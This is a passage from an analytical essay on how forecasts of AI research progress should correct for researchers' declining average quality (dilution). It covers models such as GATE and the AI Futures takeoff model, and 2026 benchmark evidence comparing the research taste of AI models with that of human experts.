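Adding copies of an AI model does not lower the copies' average ability, so the true r applies and a forecast that uses the headcount-based r is too low. Progress accelerates if the true r is above 1, which happens when the headcount-based r is above 1 − δ. If δ is 0.5, a headcount-based r just above 0.5 would be enough for progress to accelerate.

The next table starts from a headcount-based r of 0.9, which on its own implies that progress will slow down. It assumes that AI does all the research and that λ is 1.

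| δ in the historical data | True r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Pace of progress after ten doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 8% longer | 0.46 times |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 7% shorter | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 27% shorter | 22 times |

Chan and colleagues apply Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, about 1.2 to 1.9, to a fully automated workforce. They forecast that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. Ho and Whitfill's estimates rely on counts of papers or authors, so any dilution in those counts would make the acceleration faster. In the simple model with λ equal to 1, the time needed for a tenfold rise is inversely proportional to 1 − 1/r. Starting from an r of 1.5, a δ of 0.2 would cut the time from 1.5 years to about 1.1,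 and a δ of 0.5 would halve it.

These calculations cover the growth of an AI workforce that already does all the research. During the transition before then, the quality of each AI system compared with the people it joins also matters.

| Who joins | Effective input if δ is 0.2 | Effective input if δ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with dilution continuing as before | 6.3 times | 3.2 times |
| AI systems as able as the original marginal researcher | 8.2 times | 5.5 times |
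| AI systems as able as the original average researcher | 10 times | 10 times |

A forecast fitted to headcount gives the results in the first row no matter who joins. It would be right about AI systems only if each had 59% of the average person's ability when δ is 0.2, or 24% when δ is 0.5. If they had less ability, the forecast would be too high. Copies of the same model may also have similar ideas and so duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ.

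The other large assumption is that research has enough computing power. Companies need chips to run AI systems that work as researchers, and more chips for those systems' experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI systems match experts at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But adding AI researchers would not by itself increase the supply of chips for experiments.

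In the previous section's illustration, where labour makes up a third of research input, the return to labour alone is 0.30 without dilution, 0.31 if δ is 0.2 and 0.34 if δ is 0.5. In all three cases, progress would slow if the computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Correcting for dilution can turn a forecast slowdown into an acceleration only if researchers can do without extra experiments, or if the number of chips for running experiments also increases.

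### How forecasting models treat researchers

Published models differ in whether they count people, count money or include skill directly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) counts money. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and users can simulate how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. In the notation used here, its equation for software is

growth of A = constant × A^(φ − 1) × (research spending)^λ

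Epoch AI chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. To account for quality, a user would divide spending by the price of a fixed amount of constant-quality research. Suppose spending grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and this price at 10%. Effective input then grows at 30%, so the spending figure overstates its growth rate by a third.

Epoch AI suggests that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 would correct the error in this example. But if AI later makes research of the same quality cheaper instead of more expensive, a forecast with a λ of 0.75 will underestimate progress.

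In *GATE*, progress also slows as software approaches a maximum efficiency. For example, if the maximum is a millionfold improvement, then once software has improved a thousandfold, its efficiency grows at half the rate the equation above implies. A correction for dilution therefore has less effect on the later years of a simulation.

Tadepalli counts laboratory staff and asks whether AI progress could accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips. In the model, this requires efficiency to improve fast enough to expand the AI workforce, and AI to take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to people don't hold back progress.

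Each requirement has its own measure of returns, which must be above 1, and staff growth is the denominator of both. A quality term would multiply staff growth by (1 − δ), which would raise both measures, as the next table shows. The first row is from Tadepalli, and the simulation shares in the other rows are rough estimates from the published distributions.

| δ among laboratory staff | Returns in efficiency | Returns in the range of tasks AI can do | Share of simulations in which progress accelerates |
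|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 3.45 | 49% |
| 0.07 | 1.15 | 3.71 | about 56% |
| 0.2 | 1.34 | 4.31 | about 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 6.90 | about 95% |

The correction is modest with a δ of 0.07, the value that Ekerdt and Wu's earnings data imply for graduates. Nothing suggests that laboratory hiring has diluted ability as much as a δ of 0.5 would imply. All four percentages may be too high because the model omits the computing power for experiments.

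The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, represents differences in skill directly. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model calculates a company's research effort by multiplying the average taste of its researchers by the rate at which the company completes experiments.

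The model's milestones also depend on differences between people. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher in a company. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds that person by twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one. AI systems replace the people they outperform, starting with the weakest, so average taste rises slowly at first and then much faster as the AI systems overtake everyone else.

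The model would represent dilution as lower average taste among the human staff. The best researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55. If a company doubled its staff by hiring people one standard deviation below its existing researchers, average taste would fall by 18%. If the company had no spare chips, it would complete few extra experiments, and total research effort could fall.

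This is partly a result of using an average. A real company can let its best researchers choose the experiments and have newcomers carry them out. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* argues that two very good researchers cannot replace an exceptional one when the work requires deep intuition about which experiments to run. If so, hiring weaker researchers barely changes how well a company chooses experiments. The ability of the few people who make those choices would be a better input to a forecast than headcount or average ability.

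Many of the forecast's parameters are guesses, as its developers acknowledge, and the value of research taste is among the hardest to check. In the model, though, progress can accelerate with no additional researchers or chips if research taste improves quickly enough, an effect that headcount does not measure.

### Headcount and AI research in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing so much of the research at the leading companies that headcount was a poor measure of their research input. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If each employee did as much work as before, total work per employee, including AI's, rose by about a third in those five months. A company whose staff grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's reportedly has, would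 add about 40% to its headcount in the same time.

Counting work this way probably exaggerates AI's contribution, because companies are likely to hand over the easiest tasks first. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that took experienced people hours or days to complete. Forecasts therefore need to compare the quality of the work as well as its quantity.

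In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that quality. They created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on them. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

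At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay.

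Many of the experts had recently worked at leading laboratories, and the comparison used only the best of them on each task. The best AI system is therefore better at this skill than the average human researcher, and far better than the marginal one. A forecast that assumes AI systems only match the average researcher would be too low.

The advantage also grew quickly. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, AI models would take about one month to make up for a 20% fall in human researchers' average taste. Copies of one model are equally able, but each new model is better than the last, so forecasts need to include both the number of copies and the improvement between models.

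In the same experiment, the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no recent acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that people were more original. But the experts were better at telling a real improvement from random variation. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment.

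Each task also had a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers at a laboratory often have to decide how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect. The experts never attempted this version, so the result does not show whether people would have done better.

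The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. Anthropic tested something closer to this in TASTE, in which models judge proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the test's preferred choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. AI can therefore be better than experts at planning experiments and still worse at judging research proposals. A forecast with a single quality term would not capture that difference.

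Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste improves into the AI Futures model. This raised the share of simulations in which taste alone could drive an accelerating series of improvements from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that judgement about which problems to study improves as fast as the skill they measured, and that the trend since December 2025 continues.

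They also extended the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which treats research labour as a quantity and leaves taste, the ability to choose good experiments, for later work. In the extended model, better taste could make AI progress self-sustaining, but mainly if AI directed all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If people still received a third of research spending, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of that spending. This limit could matter, because Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power takes 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, and much of that computing is for experiments.

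In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, and links it to a faster launch schedule. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean progress is accelerating.

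If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research input every year to keep progress steady. AI can provide a growing share of that input. Counting only staff leaves out AI's share, and for recent years this omission offsets some of the error from dilution.

A better measure would add up the work of people and AI systems, weight each by its quality, and treat the computing power for experiments as a separate input. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the computing power that runs AI systems doing research. Spending figures would not measure the quality of the researchers, so companies would also need to test people and AI systems on the same tasks over time.
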